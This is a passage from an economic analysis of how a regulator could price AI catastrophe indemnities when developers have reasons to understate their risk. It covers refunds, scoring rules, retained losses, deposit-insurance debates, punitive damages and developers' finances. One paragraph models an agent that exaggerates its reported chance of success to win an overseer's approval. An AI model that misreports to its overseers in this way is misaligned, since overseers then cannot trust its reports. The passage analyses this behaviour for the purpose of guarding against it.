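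These sums are small compared with the refunds, which cost up to $1.75 billion for each high-risk developer. Boutilier calls this figure the maximum utility gap, the difference in value to the expert between its best and worst decisions, and notes that a principal must be ready to pay that much when the two sides' interests conflict directly. Their interests conflict directly here because every developer prefers the lowest band. Requiring only weak participation would hardly reduce the cost, because a low-risk developer won't join if it has to pay more than $250 million, and the scheme charges every developer about the same.

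If the agency can compel developers to report, it can add the same fixed charge to every developer's bill without changing which report is best for each of them. Trout's proposal would allow this because it makes the survey compulsory. Suppose there are three developers, one in each band, whose premiums total $3.25 billion. With voluntary reporting and full refunds, the agency keeps about $750 million. With compulsory reporting, it can charge each developer about $1.08 billion and keep the full $3.25 billion. But the low-risk developer then pays $833 million more than its original premium, while the high-risk developer pays $917 million less.

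The agency could also announce that any developer that stays silent will pay the top premium. Developers would then accept any charge up to $2 billion, provided they could not do without the indemnity.

### What the refund gives up

With the refund, a developer that reports a higher risk pays no more on balance, apart from a few million dollars of score, whether or not participation is compulsory. The $300 million safeguard described earlier, which cuts the risk from 2% to 1%, would lower the premium by $1 billion without the refund. With the refund, it saves the developer only about $4 million, so the developer won't install it.

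Full refunds are a worse way to set a premium than leaving out the developer's own report. They make the fee nearly the same for every developer, whereas without the report it would still vary with outsiders' estimates.

Refunds are more useful when the report triggers something other than a payment. The earlier rule requires $5 billion of extra testing for any developer that reports a risk above 1%. The regulator can pay $5 billion to each developer it tests, or charge $5 billion to each developer it exempts. Either way, developers end up with the same amount of money whether or not they are tested, so a small score is enough to make them report honestly, and the testing goes to those that believe their risk is above 1%. The refund costs the treasury $5 billion per developer tested, while the charge would be hard to defend politically because it falls on the safest developers.

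Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, suggest that the regulator can avoid both by leaving the incentive to lie in place and moving the threshold to allow for it. In their example, an agent asks for permission to act and reports its chance of success, and the overseer wants to approve any agent whose true chance is at least 40%. The agent is scored with a quadratic rule, which penalizes an exaggeration by its square, and approval is worth 0.09 on the same scale. An agent at 40% will therefore exaggerate by up to 30 percentage points (0.3² = 0.09) and claim 70%. An agent below 40% would have to exaggerate by more to reach 70%, and would lose more than approval is worth. The overseer can therefore approve exactly the agents it wants by accepting only reports of at least 70%.

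The same adjustment works for the testing rule in principle. With a logarithmic score and a reward scale of $1 trillion, a developer that believes its risk is 1% would report a figure as low as about 0.3% to avoid $5 billion of testing. A threshold of 0.3% would then exempt exactly the developers whose true estimate is 1% or less. But a developer that reported 0.3% would owe about $5.8 trillion after a catastrophe. A smaller reward scale would not help much, because a penalty with a 1% chance of being owed must be at least $500 billion to outweigh a certain saving of $5 billion.

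### When the agency doesn't know the stake

The agency knows the premium difference but may not know how much a high reported risk would cost the developer through delays, lawsuits, nervous investors or a damaged reputation. If the agency refunds the wrong amount, the developer may still gain by lying. Boutilier argues that a principal usually has at least a rough idea of the stakes, and he calculates how much the remaining uncertainty matters.

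He represents that uncertainty by δ. The principal knows only a range for the expert's value for each decision, and δ is the width of the widest range. Suppose the regulator knows only that the middle band costs a developer between nothing and $200 million beyond the premium, and that the high band costs between $300 million and $500 million. Both ranges are $200 million wide, so δ is $200 million.

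If the true costs are zero in the middle band and $500 million in the high band, the developer gains $500 million by moving from high to middle, on top of the premium saving. An agency that guessed $200 million and $300 million would refund only $100 million, leaving a gain of $400 million, or 2δ. An agency that took the midpoint of each range would refund $300 million, leaving $200 million, or δ. Boutilier proves that the gain from lying never exceeds 2δ if the agency's guesses all fall within the ranges, and never exceeds δ if it picks the same point in every range.

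How far the developer will lie for that gain depends on the curvature m, which measures how quickly the expected score falls as a report moves away from the truth. For smooth scores, Boutilier's limits on the size of the lie are √(4δ/m) in general and √(2δ/m) if the principal picks the same point in every range. He measures distance across the probabilities of both outcomes, so one percentage point on the risk of catastrophe counts as √2 points. For a quadratic rule with reward scale b, m equals b, and the limits on the reported risk match the earlier formula √(G/b), with an outside gain G of 2δ or δ. With δ at $200 million, they are as follows:

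| Reward scale b, quadratic rule | Largest lie, any guesses within the ranges | Largest lie, same point in every range |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 4.5 percentage points | 3.2 percentage points |
| $8 trillion | 0.7 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| $200 trillion | 0.14 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |

So an agency that refunds the premium difference perfectly, but is unsure about another $200 million, may again need a reward scale in the trillions. Stopping a developer that believes the risk is 2% from gaining $200 million by reporting just under 1.5% takes a scale of $8 trillion under the quadratic rule and about $260 billion under the logarithmic rule. Even under the logarithmic rule, the developer would owe about $1 trillion after a catastrophe. Boutilier recommends concentrating the curvature around the thresholds, since a lie that doesn't change the decision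 does no harm.

These bounds assume the worst case, in which the agency's guesses are wrong by as much as possible and in the most harmful direction. An error that is the same for every band cancels out, and an actual error of $20 million would need only a tenth of the reward. A developer far from a threshold would also have to tell a much larger lie to gain anything. But the agency could not tell from the reports which of these cases it was in.

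More ingenious payments can't remove the problem entirely. Suppose the extra testing would cost one developer $3 billion and another $5 billion, and the agency doesn't know which is which. At the threshold, the refund has to equal the developer's cost. If it is too small, developers just above the threshold will report that they are just below it, and if it is too large, developers just below will report that they are just above. No single refund can equal both developers' costs. Cowgill (2026) proves a general version of this result in *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*. If the forecaster could have either of the same two stakes in the decision at every forecast, and the decision-maker asks only for the forecast, complete honesty is possible only when the decision doesn't depend on the forecast.

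The principal can ask for the stake as well, but must then pay for two pieces of private information. In Cowgill's example, a firm gains $1 million from an expansion if demand is high and loses $1 million if it is low. The manager who forecasts demand has a private stake in the expansion worth between −$5,000 and $5,000. If the firm kept the approval rule that would be best if it could see the forecast, it would have to leave the manager with about $121,000 on average to get honest reports. The best available rule cuts this to about $4,000, but leads to worse decisions that cost the firm about $2,900. Cowgill also finds that the value of learning the stake is proportional to the stake's range raised to the power of two-thirds, so making the range a thousand times smaller makes that value only about a hundred times smaller.

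An agency might instead accept some dishonesty and try to limit the damage. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) considers an organiser who knows only an upper limit on the experts' stakes and has a fixed budget for payments. It proves that, under any payment and decision rule, there are beliefs for which the decision misses its target by at least an amount proportional to the stakes divided by the budget. For a premium based on an average of n reports, the error is roughly L² / (n × budget), where L is the coverage, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With $100 billion of coverage, keeping the premium within $100 million of its honest level would take a budget of around $100 trillion for a single report, or around $1 trillion for a hundred reports of which only the developer's was biased. These budgets are for the worst case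 across all beliefs from 0 to 100%, so an agency concerned only with rare events might need less.

Wüthrich and colleagues are more optimistic about experts whose only stake is a bribe. With these experts, a large enough budget can prevent manipulation completely by making bribes cost more than they bring in. This is encouraging for a scheme that pays a developer's employees, whom the company might reward for a low premium. But the result doesn't cover employees who own shares, because they have a stake of their own.

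Checking forecasts against a track record wouldn't reveal the stake either. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that an interested expert can pass such a test with forecasts that are right on average but less informative than the truth. A developer with equal numbers of systems at 0.5% and 1.5% risk could report 1% for all of them. Catastrophes are also too rare to provide much of a record.

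### Secret and random decision rules

If the agency doesn't want to pay refunds, it can make lying less rewarding by keeping secret where the high premium band starts. A developer that believes its risk is 2% saves $1 billion by reporting just under 1.5% if it knows the high band starts there. If it thinks the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere between 1% and 2%, the same lie works only half the time and saves $500 million on average. Lowering the estimate further saves another $100 million on average for each tenth of a percentage point, down to a report of 1%. Secrecy therefore turns the bands back into a premium proportional to reported risk, which gives developers an incentive to understate it.

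Boutilier concludes that secrecy reduces the incentive to misreport but does not eliminate it. Secrecy would also be awkward for a premium meant to show developers what they save by becoming safer, and developers would learn about the boundaries from their bills anyway. A compensation rule works whether or not the policy is secret. The agency can publish the score and promise to subtract whatever its decision turns out to be worth to the developer, as long as the developer can verify the decision afterwards.

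Randomness has a similar effect, though it makes the decisions less accurate, as the noise described earlier does. If the chance of testing rises gradually with the reported risk, a small lie changes that chance only slightly. Boutilier suggests that a sufficiently curved score could make experts fully honest under such a policy. But if the score is smooth, it can only bring them close to honesty because, as Lovén and Tarkoma explain, an expert's best report moves away from the truth wherever a slightly different report would lead to a decision the expert prefers.

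### Hanson's insurance game

None of these methods corrects the distortion that arises when a developer values money more after a catastrophe. To address this problem, the economist Robin Hanson proposed an insurance game that participants play before they receive any relevant private information. If they reach an equilibrium, they will afterwards treat payments in lottery tickets as though they were risk-neutral, had no stake in the event and had all started from the same known prior. Paying them in tickets under a proper scoring rule then reveals the probability each participant would reach by updating that prior on their new evidence.

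This would usually be enough for an agency, which wants the developer's evidence rather than its personal outlook. But the game doesn't remove the incentive to report a lower risk when the premium depends on the report. The agency would still have to refund the saving the developer gives up by reporting honestly, or separate the report from the fee. The developer would also have to play the game before it had private evidence about its systems, and an established developer already has some.

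## The view that the developer should keep part of the loss

Drivers who accept a large deductible on their car insurance probably don't expect many accidents, and insurers can learn this without asking them for a forecast. Supporters of retention, the part of a loss that the insured party bears itself, would price an AI indemnity the same way. The developer's choice from a menu of contracts would reveal its estimate of the risk.

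Suppose the possible loss is again $100 billion. A developer can pay $1.1 billion a year for full cover, or it can pay $0.8 billion for partial cover and bear the first $20 billion of the loss itself. If it believes the risk is 1%, it prefers partial cover, which costs it $1 billion on average ($0.8 billion plus 1% of $20 billion). If it believes the risk is 2%, partial cover costs it $1.2 billion on average, so it prefers full cover. The agency learns which developers think their risk is above 1.5% without paying anyone for a forecast.

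Retention also rewards safety measures that outsiders can't see, because a developer that makes a catastrophe less likely is less likely to lose the $20 billion. A fee based on other people's estimates can't do this. But the prices in the example are far from fair. Full cover for a developer with a 2% risk costs the government $2 billion a year on average, and the developer pays only $1.1 billion.

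### Why the charge can't rise faster than the retained loss

The price of full cover is low because of a limit that applies to every scheme in which payments depend only on the developer's report and on whether the catastrophe happens.

Let N(r) be the developer's payoff if it reports r and no catastrophe occurs, and C(r) its payoff if one does. Both include everything that the scheme affects, such as the premium, any reward or refund, and the part of the loss that the developer bears. If the developer believes the probability is p, then

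expected payoff = p × C(r) + (1 − p) × N(r)

For any one report, this is a straight line in p with slope C(r) − N(r), which is the swing. Each possible report has its own line. When honesty is the best policy, a developer with belief p gets the highest payoff that any of these lines offers at p. So its expected payoff, V(p), traces the upper edge of the whole set of lines. The upper edge of a set of straight lines can bend upwards but never downwards, which makes V a convex function. Its slope at each point is the slope of the line that forms the edge there:

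slope of V at p = C(p) − N(p) = swing

A fair premium for full cover rises by L for each unit of probability, or by $1 billion per percentage point when L is $100 billion. For the developer's expected cost to rise that fast, V must have a slope of −L, so the developer must be $100 billion worse off if the catastrophe happens, just as it would be with no indemnity. If the government covers the whole loss and the developer has no other stake through the scheme, the developer is no worse off if the catastrophe happens, so V is flat and every developer pays the same whatever its risk. Refunds come close to this case.

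Because V is convex, its slope never falls as p increases. A riskier developer must therefore keep no more of the loss than a safer one, so the agency has to offer the most generous cover to the riskiest developers.

The limit is a minimum, and the logarithmic rewards described earlier far exceeded it, with a charge of $4.2 trillion after a catastrophe. Even if it reported nothing, a developer that bore the whole $100 billion loss would face an average cost of $1 billion at a 1% risk and $2 billion at a 2% risk. The loss would give the developer a reason to prevent a catastrophe but would not depend on its report, so a small proper score would be enough to get an honest estimate.

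The argument assumes that the developer is risk-neutral, that it would hold the same belief under any contract, and that the agency has no other signal to base payments on. In practice, a developer that kept more of the loss might take more care, or it might take new risks after signing. *Microeconomics of Banking* (Freixas and Rochet, 2008) describes such risk-taking in deposit insurance, where the managers of a weak bank can gamble on a recovery before the insurer adjusts the premium. Peers' reports are another signal the agency could use, which is how the bets on them could work with stakes of a few billion dollars.

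### A menu of two contracts

Suppose every developer has either a 1% or a 2% risk of causing a $100 billion loss, and the agency wants to charge each one a fair premium. It offers full cover for $2 billion, which is fair for a 2% risk. It also offers a contract under which the developer keeps an amount K of the loss and pays a premium of 1% of the rest, which is fair for a 1% risk. A high-risk developer that took the second contract would pay a premium of 1% of ($100 billion − K) and expect to lose 2% of K, for a total of $1 billion plus 1% of K. This costs it less than full cover unless K is $100 billion, which would leave low-risk developers with no cover.

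If the low-risk developer keeps less, the agency has to cut the price of full cover. The table shows the highest price at which a high-risk developer would still choose it:

| Loss kept by low-risk developer | Its fair premium | Its total expected cost | Highest price for full cover | Average public loss per high-risk developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.0 billion | $1 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
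| $20 billion | $0.8 billion | $1 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.8 billion |
| $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $100 billion | $0 | $1 billion | $2.0 billion | $0 |

With retention of $20 billion, the high-risk developer pays only $0.2 billion more than the low-risk one in total, although the fair difference is $1 billion. The agency could avoid the public loss by raising both prices by $0.8 billion, but low-risk developers would then pay twice the fair premium for their cover. Any equal change to both prices would leave the gap at $0.2 billion.

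Offering more contracts doesn't help. If the retention fell evenly from $20 billion for a developer with a 1% risk to nothing for one with a 2% risk, their total costs would differ by only $0.1 billion, because the average retention between them would be $10 billion.

The same arithmetic shows which safeguards a developer would install at a given retention. The safeguard discussed earlier, which costs $300 million and halves a 2% risk, saves a developer only $200 million a year if the menu has a retention of $20 billion, so the developer won't install it unless the retention is at least $30 billion. In the layered scheme that CSIS cites, private parties would bear roughly the first $500 million of a loss. If one developer bore all of that, cutting its risk by a percentage point would save it $5 million.

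Beyond some point, a larger retention may not make developers more careful. Trout suspects that making them liable for much more than about $200 billion would lead them to scale back their work rather than do it more safely. The example stays below that figure.

### How caution improves the menu

A risk-averse developer would pay more than a retained loss's average cost to avoid it, so a smaller retention is enough to deter high-risk developers from choosing the cheaper contract. In *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976) model a market where customers know their own accident risk and insurers don't. Customers differ only in their risk, all are risk-averse, and each may buy only one policy. Insurers care about average profit, and any insurer may enter the market.

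If this market reaches an equilibrium, the two groups buy different policies. High-risk customers get full cover at a fair price for their risk. Low-risk customers also pay a fair price for their risk but get only partial cover, as much as insurers can offer without attracting high-risk customers. The two groups can't share one policy, because a rival could offer slightly less cover at a slightly lower price and attract only the low-risk customers.

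The two-contract menu has the same structure when the developer is risk-averse, but the amounts change. Suppose a developer is worth $200 billion and cares equally about each percentage change in its wealth, which economists call logarithmic utility. If both contracts are fairly priced, a low-risk developer has to keep about $69 billion of the loss, instead of the $100 billion it would keep if it were risk-neutral. A developer worth $120 billion would have to keep about $58 billion, since losing any given sum would hurt it more. One worth $1 trillion would have to keep about $91 billion, close to the risk-neutral amount.

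So caution helps, but these retentions are still very large, and many companies are less cautious than the example supposes. Rothschild and Stiglitz mention the common view that an insurer whose shareholders hold diversified portfolios should maximise its expected profit. That argument applies just as well to a developer with many outside shareholders.

The burden of separating the two groups falls on low-risk developers. In the example with $200 billion of wealth, carrying the retained risk is as bad for a low-risk developer as losing another $156 million a year for certain. High-risk developers gain nothing from this because they pay the full $2 billion either way. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that everyone could be at least as well off if high-risk customers admitted they were high-risk.

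Everyone can even be better off if the insurer learns nothing about each developer's risk. If fewer than about 15% of the developers were high-risk, a single full-cover contract priced at the average risk of all the developers would cost less than $1.16 billion, and the low-risk developers would prefer it to bearing $69 billion of the loss. Rothschild and Stiglitz found that in a competitive market, insurers' temptation to offer such a contract can leave no stable set of policies. A government that is the only insurer doesn't have that problem, but it would have to decide whether information about risk was worth making low-risk developers worse off.

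Two of the model's other assumptions fit AI poorly. Rothschild and Stiglitz restrict the model to risks that an insurer can spread over many customers, and they exclude disasters such as nuclear war or plague. They also assume that each customer can buy only one policy, an assumption they call objectionable. If a developer could choose the $20 billion retention and then insure that $20 billion elsewhere, the agency could no longer infer much about the developer's risk from its choice. The agency would have to forbid this and watch for financial contracts with the same effect.

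### The dispute over deposit insurance

Economists have argued about a very similar problem in banking. Banks pay premiums for deposit insurance, which repays depositors if a bank fails. The dispute is over whether the insurer can charge every bank a fair premium when a bank knows its own risk better than the insurer does.

In *Is Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance Possible?* (1992), Chan, Greenbaum and Thakor concluded that it generally isn't possible in a competitive, deregulated banking industry. In their scheme, the premium depends on the capital a bank reports, but they found the same problem with other ways of sorting banks. They allowed for exceptions when banks are subsidised in proportion to their deposits, or when the insurer is less risk-averse than everyone else in the economy.

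Freixas and Rochet's textbook gives a short version of the proof in which each bank chooses how many deposits to take. Suppose a bank with a 1% chance of failing holds $10 billion of deposits and pays a fair premium of $100 million. A bank with a 2% chance of failing could take the same amount and pay the same premium for insurance worth $200 million. At fair prices it would otherwise gain nothing from its insurance, so it copies the safer bank, and it would do the same for any amount of deposits above zero.

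The same convexity limit applies here, with deposits in place of coverage. If every bank pays exactly what its insurance is worth, the gain from insurance is zero at every level of risk. The slope of that gain is then also zero, and since the slope equals the amount insured, the amount insured must be zero.

Freixas and Rochet (1995, published in a journal in 1998) replied in *Fair pricing of deposit insurance*, subtitled "Is it possible? Yes. Is it desirable? No". They objected that the earlier model gave private banks no real economic reason to manage deposits. Once banks have such a reason, fair premiums become possible.

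For example, suppose banks earn 1% a year on deposits by providing payment services, and a bank with a 2% risk has $20 billion of deposits. At a fair premium it makes $200 million. If it copied a safer bank with $10 billion of deposits, it would still make $200 million, half from services and half from underpriced insurance. Both banks can therefore pay fair premiums, as long as the safer one stays at $10 billion. The safer bank would like to be larger, but then the riskier bank would copy it.

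Fair premiums are undesirable here because they keep safe banks too small. Suppose there are two safe banks for each risky one, and the insurer takes $50 million off the risky bank's premium and adds $25 million to each safe bank's. The risky bank now makes $250 million, so it has less reason to copy the safe banks, and the surcharge reduces its incentive further. The safe banks can grow to $13.75 billion, and each makes $112.5 million after the surcharge instead of $100 million. Every bank is better off than under fair premiums. Freixas and Rochet explain in their textbook that, in general, subsidies between banks can benefit all of them when risk is private information. They add that such subsidies may also keep inefficient banks in business, so the best premiums must balance the two effects.

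The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that private information makes fair pricing costly, but they differ over whether banks gain anything else from taking deposits. AI developers probably do gain something from an indemnity besides the expected payout, especially if the law forbids them to train large models without one. An agency could use that extra benefit to sort developers by risk. But the banking research suggests that the lowest-risk developers would then have to accept less cover or smaller training runs than they wanted, while the most dangerous ones operated at full size.

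Later proposals vary who bears the loss. *Fairly priced deposit insurance under adverse selection* (2003) offers full cover to high-risk banks and partial cover to low-risk ones, as the two-contract menu does. It also finds that low-risk banks can get full cover if the government can regulate deposit interest rates. *Optimal regulation of a fully insured deposit banking system* protects all depositors and combines different capital requirements with premiums that fall as capital rises. Freixas and Rochet's textbook describes a scheme of this type. For AI, a scheme like this would compensate victims in full, but the first part of the money would come from capital the developer had set aside. The developer would still bear part of the loss, and victims wouldn't depend on its ability to pay.

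### Premiums charged after an accident

Nuclear operators already share a form of retention. According to aashishreddy's commentary on AI insurance, the Price-Anderson Act requires each licensee to buy private insurance and also to pay retrospective premiums, which fall due only after a major accident.

A retrospective premium has the same financial effect on the developer that causes a catastrophe as keeping part of the loss. If five AI developers split a $100 billion loss equally, each would owe $20 billion. A developer whose own annual risk rose from 1% to 2% would expect to pay $0.2 billion more a year, the same as if it had kept $20 billion of its own loss. Its four rivals would together expect to pay the other $0.8 billion of the increase in expected losses.

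This gives the rivals a reason to care about the risk. A developer that thought a competitor was careless would want it to stop, or at least want the agency to know. Nuclear operators have acted on a similar shared interest through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and circulates good practice. Trout describes a case in which the institute took the unusual step of sharing warnings that had been ignored with a utility's board and the regulator, which led to the dismissal of two senior executives. He attributes the industry's success at regulating itself partly to its dependence on fragile public trust, so the retrospective premiums may deserve only some of the credit.

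The shared charge also has a drawback. After a rival's catastrophe, a developer with a 0.1% risk pays the same $20 billion as a developer with a 2% risk, though neither can do much to prevent a rival's catastrophe. The agency could charge the careful developer less only if it knew which developer that was.

### Shares in the outcome

An agency may want a developer's advice as well as a probability. It might ask which safeguards to require, or whether to allow a new model to run at all. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied how to pay for such advice. In their model, a principal asks an expert to recommend an action and predict its outcome, then follows the recommendation and pays the expert according to the prediction and the actual outcome.

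An ordinary scoring rule fails at this because it rewards predictability. In one of their examples, the best action leads to one of several equally likely outcomes, while a bad action always leads to the same bad outcome. An expert paid by the quadratic rule recommends the bad action because its result can be predicted perfectly.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every payment rule that avoids this problem amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project. Each share might pay a dollar for every unit of value the principal obtains. If the principal offers shares at a series of rising prices, the expert buys until the next share costs more than they expect it to pay, so the principal can infer from the number bought how well the expert expects the project to go. The result rests on a convex function whose slope is the number of shares, just as the slope of V is the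 developer's stake in the loss.

The shares give the expert a strict incentive to reveal the expected value of the recommended action, but not the probability of any particular outcome. A developer could therefore tell the agency honestly how bad a model's expected effects were, but have no incentive to say whether the risk was a small chance of disaster or a large chance of minor harm.

When there are several experts, no expert can be allowed to profit from the project's failure. An agency that took advice from outside forecasters would have to make sure that none of them held bets that paid off after a catastrophe.

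Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the expert has no other interest in the decision, but a developer pays for the safeguards it recommends. The $300 million safeguard would save the public an average of $1 billion a year. A developer that held a 10% share in the public's losses would gain only $100 million from the safeguard, so it would advise against it. Its share would have to be at least 30% for it to recommend the safeguard, which is the same $30 billion retention as before.

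Oesterheld and Conitzer also discuss an alternative by Chen, Kash and colleagues, which reveals full predictions for every action. The principal chooses partly at random, so that every action has some chance of being taken, and divides the score by the chance of the action chosen. If an agency gave a model it considered dangerous a one-in-a-thousand chance of being allowed, then whenever that chance came up it would have to let the model run and multiply the score by a thousand.

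### Punitive damages for near misses

All of these schemes make the developer pay after a catastrophe, when it may be bankrupt and the courts may have stopped working. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would instead make it pay after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Weil explains in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims. He proposes using punitive damages, which a court can add to compensation for the actual harm, to "pull forward" the expected liability for those disasters.

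Suppose a developer has a 1% yearly risk of a $100 billion catastrophe and a 10% yearly risk of a small accident with the same underlying cause. If a court adds $10 billion in punitive damages to each small accident, the developer expects to pay $1 billion a year in damages, which equals the expected yearly loss from the catastrophe. A developer with twice both risks expects to pay $2 billion. The extra $1 billion matches the full difference in their expected catastrophe losses, even though only $10 billion is at stake in each small accident. The damages avoid the convexity limit because small accidents are an additional signal of risk and happen more often than catastrophes.

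The stake happens to match the largest policies on the market. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil put the current limit of liability insurance at around $10 billion. He would start with a low threshold for uninsurable harm and raise it for companies that showed they had more cover. Companies would pay ordinary compensation for harms below the threshold, and punitive damages would account for the risk of harms above it.

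The damages could still be enormous. In an example Weil gave on AXRP, a system has a 0.01% chance of killing a million people and a 0.0001% chance of wiping out humanity. With a world population of eight billion, that comes to 8,100 expected deaths. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure American regulators use, the expected harm is $81 billion, not counting future generations. A court would have to spread that sum over all the smaller accidents the system was likely to cause.

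The calculation also depends on how often small accidents happen for each catastrophe. If a developer's systems had a 1% risk of catastrophe and a 20% risk of small accidents, it would pay twice the fair amount. If the risk of small accidents were 5%, it would pay half. A developer might also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil tries to deal with this by setting higher damages when the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have done more to reduce the uninsurable risk.

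Trout raised four objections when he proposed the risk-priced indemnity as an alternative:

- The use of punitive damages would be unprecedented. It might violate the constitutional guarantee of due process, and it would require a change in doctrine that affected all of tort law.
- Accidents that are reliably related to uninsurable risks might be hard to find.
- Courts would estimate the relationship case by case, with very variable results, and would miss much of the available information.
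- Developers would get only an indirect and noisy signal about what to fix, and might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

Weil addressed some of these points in the interview, before Trout's paper appeared. He accepts that the law would have to change. Courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how large these damages can be relative to compensation. A summary of his proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, also calls for strict liability, under which victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. It acknowledges that these recommendations are much more controversial than its account of existing law.

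Weil's answer on variable awards is stronger. Juries already put figures on harms such as pain and suffering after hearing rival experts, and he argues that the awards needn't be accurate in each case. A developer decides how careful to be before it knows what a jury will award, so only the average award matters, provided juries aren't biased in one direction. This is correct for a risk-neutral developer that can pay any award. An even chance of a $5 billion or a $15 billion award deters it as much as a certain award of $10 billion.

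The argument doesn't help if good lawyers can lower the average award. A developer that expected to pay $1 billion a year in damages would save $200 million by hiring lawyers who cut awards by a fifth, without making anyone safer. The conflict of interest over risk estimates would also return, since the developer's experts would tell the jury that the risk had been small. But the jury would at least hear from the other side and know that something had gone wrong.

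Trout and Weil disagree more deeply about whether developers would receive a useful signal about what to fix. Trout wants the government to choose the survey questions, so that developers know which risks raise their fees. Weil thinks liability has the advantage that the government doesn't need to know how to make a system safe, because the companies, which have most of the expertise, would have to work it out. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) defends that position against three scholars who would use tort law mainly to fill gaps until proper regulation exists.

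The objection about finding related accidents is harder to answer, because Weil's method can deter a catastrophe only if the same dangers tend to cause smaller accidents first. If a system behaved well until it caused a disaster, the courts would have no earlier accident to punish the developer for, and a developer that expected this would have no reason to fear the damages.

Weil has since given insurance a larger role. Harvard (2026) advertised a February talk in which he would combine strict liability and punitive damages with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurance would allow larger awards to be paid, but it would also shift the loss from the developer to the insurer, and a private insurer that knew only the developer's report would face the same limit as the government. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines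 when insurance reduces harm despite weakening incentives in this way. In earlier work on nuclear power, Trout put much of his hope in inspection. Nuclear insurers send specialised engineers to examine the plants they cover, so they don't have to rely on what the operators report.

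## Whether the payments can be made and collected

A leading AI developer can easily afford a premium of $1 billion. Anthropic, for example, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, so the premium would be less than a week's revenue. But if the reward were large enough to keep a developer's report close to the truth, the developer might owe $4.2 trillion after a catastrophe, which is about 62 years of Anthropic's revenue at that rate.

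### What developers have

Anthropic's figures come from a securities filing. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) summarises the figures for Alphabet, Google's parent company, which also come from a securities filing. OpenAI is still private. Its revenue figure comes from an unnamed person quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and its operating loss comes from an investor call described by Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. OpenAI and Anthropic have calculated revenue differently in the past, so the comparison between them is rough.

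| Developer | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Operating result | Years of revenue in $4.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17 billion | loss of $0.6 billion | 62 |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | loss of $10.9 billion | 105 |
| Alphabet | $128 billion | profit of $41 billion | 8 |

Anthropic also had $146.6 billion of liquidity at the end of September, including a credit line, and its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together that is about $228 billion, minus anything it has spent since. But the company needs the money for computing. It has committed to spend $895.4 billion, including $70 billion due within a year, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion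 in expected computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Even Alphabet is short of spare cash. Its capital spending exceeded its operating cash flow by $9.1 billion in the third quarter, and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, 2026). It also lists $1.08 trillion of commitments (Rijo, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, 2026).

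Such companies could afford fines based on peers' reports. The $3 billion a developer might lose on a bet with a 60% match is about 16 days of Anthropic's revenue, although the $37 billion in the harder case is more than two quarters' revenue. A retention of $20 billion would use about a seventh of Anthropic's September liquidity. Nobody could afford the multitrillion-dollar charges. If the treasury instead paid each developer $4.2 trillion in every year without a catastrophe, it would spend more than half the annual federal budget on each developer.

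### What a regulatory delay is worth

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, outlines legislation that would slow AI development. One proposal is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. As proposed, the wait doesn't depend on what the developer says about its risk, so it gives the developer no reason to lie. If the agency used reported risks to decide who had to wait longer, developers would have a reason to understate them.

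Ninety days of Anthropic's revenue is nearly $17 billion, but this greatly overstates the cost because the developer could keep selling the new model. It would instead lose some progress on later models. Research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind, as Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The 126 days is the delay in reaching superintelligence. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates are for waits repeated on successive models, so a single wait probably delays the next product by less.

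The cost of the wait can still be roughly estimated. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If it would otherwise keep rising by that amount every quarter, a wait that delayed this growth by 30 days would lower revenue by about $1.8 billion a quarter, or about $7 billion if the effect lasted a year. Only part of that would be lost profit, since a developer that sells less also needs less computing.

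| Growth pushed back by | Share of the lost revenue that would have been profit | Cost of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 15% | $0.5 billion |
| 30 days | 50% | $3.5 billion |
| 90 days | 50% | $10.6 billion |

The 15% is Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the quarter, and the 50% is a guess at how much it keeps from an additional sale. The middle row seems the most reasonable and is close to the $5 billion cost of testing in the earlier examples. The true cost would be lower if every developer had to wait, because customers could not switch to a rival with a newer model, and higher if only one developer waited.

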